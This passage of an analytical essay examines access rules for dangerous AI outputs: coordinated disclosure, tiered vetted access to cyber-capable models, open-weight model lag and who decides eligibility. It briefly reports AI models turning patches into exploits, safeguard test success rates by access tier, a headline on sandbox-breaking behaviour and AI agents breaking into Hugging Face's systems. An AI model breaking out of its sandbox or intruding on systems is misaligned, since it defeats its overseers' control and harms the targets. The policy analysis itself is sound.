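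Such a contract would stop many attacks that begin with a stolen password. But engineers sometimes have to shut a plant down at once to prevent an explosion, even if a city loses its power. The contract would need an exception for emergencies, and unless sensors could recognise every emergency, a person would have to be able to invoke it. The designers could require three people to agree, so that an intruder would have to deceive all three. This precaution is worthwhile, but it depends on how well those people can judge who is asking them and why, just as a DNA company depends on the employee who reviews a suspicious order.

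## Deciding who may ask and who receives the answer

AI companies can also check who is asking before they release an output. The two-worlds argument applies to rules based only on the request and the output. If a rule also depends on the recipient's verified identity, a company could give the flaw report to the people who maintain the control software and refuse it to a stranger who typed the same request.

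### What an access rule can prove

An *access rule* makes the recipient part of the condition for release. Let K be a class of sensitive outputs, such as reports on flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and let C(*u*, *t*) mean that user *u* holds a valid credential at time *t*. The rule is that

if the system releases an output in K to *u* at time *t*, then C(*u*, *t*) holds.

Releasing answers only to authorized accounts is a safety property in the computer-science sense, because a single release to the wrong account violates it permanently. It also suits formal verification, because the system only has to check a register of credentials before each release, and a proof can cover every possible request, including requests from users trying to trick the system.

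But the proof takes K and C as given. It is easy to check whether an output belongs to K if K is a list of documents, but if K is "anything that would substantially help an intruder", a statistical classifier has to decide, and the proof doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes. C depends on whoever issues the credentials, and at some point a person looked at a passport or phoned an employer and decided to trust the applicant.

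The proof also can't establish what credential holders are like or what they will do later. An engineer with a valid credential might be dishonest, forward the report to a careless colleague, or leave her job next year with a grudge and take a copy with her. The company can cancel her credential to stop her from getting more reports, but she keeps the ones she has.

Even so, imperfect vetting can be worth a lot. In the earlier example with invented figures, a dangerous output raises the chance that each of ten malicious askers causes a catastrophe from 0.2% to 1%, and the expected yearly total from 0.02 to 0.1. If vetting turns away nine of the ten, the expected number is

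1 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.002 = 0.028,

which means that vetting has removed 90% of the added risk.

Screening works only if the people who pass don't share the output. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it to someone malicious. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% with ten recipients and about 63% with 1,000. A company can therefore reduce the risk by giving the output to fewer people, even if it can't verify their honesty.

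### The maintainer first

Security researchers already do this under the name of *coordinated disclosure*. As The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the standard practice, whoever finds a critical flaw reports it to the vendor and allows up to 90 days for a repair before going public. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, popularised the 90-day limit. For the flaw in the control software, the procedure would go like this:

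1. The AI's developer sends the report to the software's maintainers and nobody else.
2. The maintainers write and test a repair.
3. The utilities install it.
4. The developer publishes the report.

Written as an access rule, only C changes over time. At first only the maintainers satisfy it, and after the publication date everyone does.

Under staged disclosure, the maintainers learn of the flaw at once, and the utilities can install the repair without reading the report. This avoids the deadlock that arises when a gatekeeper withholds the report until few plants are exposed, since the plants stay exposed until the flaw is repaired. In the no-alternative case, where the intruder can't find the flaw himself, both plants are safe if their owners install the repair before he learns of the flaw.

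The procedure has worked in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used the company's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network routers. The team reported the flaws to MikroTik, which released fixes, and then confirmed that the fixes prevented the attacks the team had observed.

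However, the 90-day limit assumes that probably no one else has found the flaw. The security researcher Himanshu Anand told The Decoder that this assumption no longer holds. If thousands of people ask similar AI systems to examine the same software, some of them will find the same flaws. In the week-later case, the intruder finds the flaw on day 7 and has most of the 90 days left to use it.

The repair can also reveal the flaw, because a skilled reader can compare the old and new software. This used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic reports that advanced models have largely removed that obstacle. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report that a freely downloadable model turned security repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published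 the repairs but not yet shipped them to users. For the control software, the dangerous period begins when the maintainers release the repair and ends only when the last utility has installed it. This might take months for a utility that can't restart its plant at any time.

Finding flaws is also now much faster than repairing them, so a developer can choose the recipient of a report carefully and still protect nobody while the report sits in a maintainer's queue for a year. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its strongest models to examine their own systems. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partners and Anthropic together found more than 135,000 flaws between April and October 2026 and released over 9,300 repairs, or about 7% of the number found. Both totals are incomplete because only 33 organisations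 supplied data. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026), Anthropic admits that this work has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Restricted release in 2026

Disclosure rules apply to individual reports, but AI companies have begun to apply access rules to whole models, so that only approved users can ask for certain kinds of work.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered higher risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included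 the US government and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Beyond that group, OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for approved defenders. OpenAI says that Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and that Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research. According to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, applicants for both must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept continuous monitoring and sign a legally binding agreement.

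Anthropic has released a single model under two names. The two versions differ only in their safeguards, according to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) set out three levels of approved access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the criteria for each level and the results of a test in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each.

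| Access | Who may apply | What it permits | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | No application needed | Reviewing code, repairing known flaws, finding flaws in one's own code | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams protecting their own systems; some infrastructure operators, small firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 4 of 50 |
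| Red Team | Organisations' own attack-simulation teams and security-testing firms | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids and telecom networks | About 68%, the rate with no safeguards |

Anthropic says these results give it confidence that it can share advanced capabilities safely, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The results show that the safeguards respond to the credential, but at the Red Team level the model succeeded about as often as it did with no safeguards. Some actions are still blocked at that level, such as deploying ransomware. For most offensive work, though, protection depends on Anthropic's judgement of the applicant, which the test didn't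 measure.

Both companies have widened access since October. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers with extra identity checks, and said that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). It also offers the model to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic replaced its pair of models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor's, and the company considers them just as robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic announced that approved American public bodies can use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and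 fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Some of this access reaches people whom neither company has vetted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into products and services for their own clients. A proof about OpenAI's access rule would cover the release to IBM but not what IBM's clients receive. Anthropic's approach is more cautious. Its business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, but only through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs, which limits what they can ask for instead of checking who they are.

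Neither company appears to have published how often approved users abuse their access. The companies do publish figures on flaws found and requests blocked, which measure the benefit of these programmes and the inconvenience to users. To estimate the risk, an outsider would need to know how many approved accounts the companies had investigated and suspended. Even a report of no abuse would be hard to interpret, because abuse might have gone undetected.

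### Context the model doesn't have

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known argument for looking beyond the model, using phishing as its example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many ordinary emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model writing the email is never given. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails.

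They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to ensure that a model doesn't help is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. They make a few exceptions for content that is unacceptable however it is used, such as sexual images of children. For everything else, they conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners are one example, and verified control software would be another.

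This is close to the two-worlds argument, and it seems right about models. Anthropic's split release is an example. If the same model suits the public with one set of safeguards and approved specialists with another, its safety can't depend on the model alone.

Developers can still act against misuse. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him less than the titles suggest, since they accept that training models to refuse some requests is useful. They also identify a place where developers can intervene. A company that runs its own model can keep records of what people ask, investigate suspicious accounts and suspend them.

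They argue that this is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, take time to decide, and use an attack as evidence of the user's intent. The threat of suspension or prosecution might also deter some people.

Access rules add to this advantage by giving the company information about the user before the first request. Together, vetting and monitoring could catch an approved user whose purpose changes, if the change shows in his requests. For this reason, Anthropic's programme generally requires users to let the company retain data, though some organisations with an existing exemption can take part without doing so. But the company can monitor only what happens on its own servers. If an approved user requests a single report that he has good reason to read for his job, and then passes it to an intruder, the company's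 records will contain nothing unusual. An investigation after the attack might identify him, but too late to protect the second utility.

### What a four-month lead is worth

An access rule binds only the company that adopts it. The most serious competition comes from *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody checks the credentials of people who run these models on their own computers, and nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded.

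Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of ability. The lag in cybersecurity may be slightly longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for earlier models, and Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

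Tom Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that the gap is too small for restrictions to matter much. He reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful offensive capabilities away from malicious people.

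Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar view of open models by different reasoning. In 2024 they judged that such models added little risk in cybersecurity compared with the tools and defences that already existed. The comparison was sensible, but the conclusion no longer holds up well, at least for software that people are slow to update. An open-weight model that can cheaply turn published patches into attacks adds a risk that the models of early 2024 didn't.

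Whether four months is enough depends on what defenders do with the time. In effect, the lag turns the no-alternative case into a four-months-later case. The intruder can't get the report from the closed model's developer, so he waits for an open model that can find the same flaw. Suppose that in each month after the closed model finds the flaw, a fifth of the plants that still have it install the repair. The share still exposed after *n* months is 0.8ⁿ:

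| Months of delay | Plants still exposed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |

A four-month delay would protect more than half the plants, including the first utility's if its engineers work quickly. It would not protect a plant whose owner never installs repairs. If maintainers take all of the usual 90 days before disclosure, the utilities would have only about a month to install the repairs.

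These figures assume that the open model arrives exactly on schedule. An average lag across many tests doesn't show when an open model will be able to find one particular flaw. An open model might already be able to find it, but nobody has thought to ask.

A restricted release can also give defenders a lead more than once, because each new closed model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders who get it first can repair them before open models catch up. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had found flaws at roughly twice the rate of the previous version, so Firefox evidently still had flaws to find. How much repeated leads help depends on whether repairs keep pace with discoveries, and judging by the Glasswing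 figures, they haven't so far.

A delay helps less in biology than in software. Four months is long enough to repair a program, but not usually to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone who needs it. The delay could still give DNA companies time to update their screening before open models improve.

Keeping open models weak would lengthen the lead, but it would also take tools away from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both are fair points in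 favour of giving defenders access before everyone else, which companies can do only with models they host.

### Who decides

Even when access rules work, they concentrate powerful tools among the people a company approves of and exclude some people who have good reasons to want those tools.

Some security researchers have already complained to TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In a test that it-daily reported in August, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for offensive security work, and the Daybreak Blue version answered about 2%. Blue is meant for defensive work, so a low figure isn't necessarily a failure, but a researcher who has to demonstrate a flaw before a vendor will take it seriously gains very little from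 joining. Individual researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team access, whatever their record.

In the running example, both utilities would probably qualify for some form of access, but the first has engineers who know how to apply and what to ask, while the second might have nobody with the time. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services, and Anthropic's new programme for critical infrastructure includes on-site engineers. These programmes should reduce exclusion through lack of money or staff, but they don't give anyone outside the companies a say in who qualifies.

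Anthropic, OpenAI and, increasingly, the US government now make these decisions. Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the government. The technology site tbreak reports that Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, and that Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June after a US government order. A utility in Dubai or Lagos therefore depends on decisions by a foreign government that has no obligation to consider its interests. OpenAI has given access to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and several European national agencies, which spreads the benefit further, but mostly among American allies.

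This falls well short of the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally want for deciding how much risk is acceptable. An access rule is part of the specification, and its criteria determine who bears which risk. Stricter vetting denies help to more legitimate users but exposes the public to fewer people who should have been refused. No one has consulted the people affected by that choice, who include every customer of both utilities.

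Governments have a better claim than companies to speak for the public, but the public can still deliberate about the criteria for access: which outputs need a credential, what evidence an applicant must provide, how many malicious users it is acceptable to admit for each honest one refused, and who hears an appeal. This doesn't require a public debate about each applicant, which would be impractical, or the names of OpenAI's testers, which OpenAI has a plausible reason to keep secret because intruders could use a published list to choose whose accounts to steal. A verifier could then prove that the system applies the agreed criteria to every request, though it could prove the same thing about criteria that a company wrote in private to favour its largest customers.
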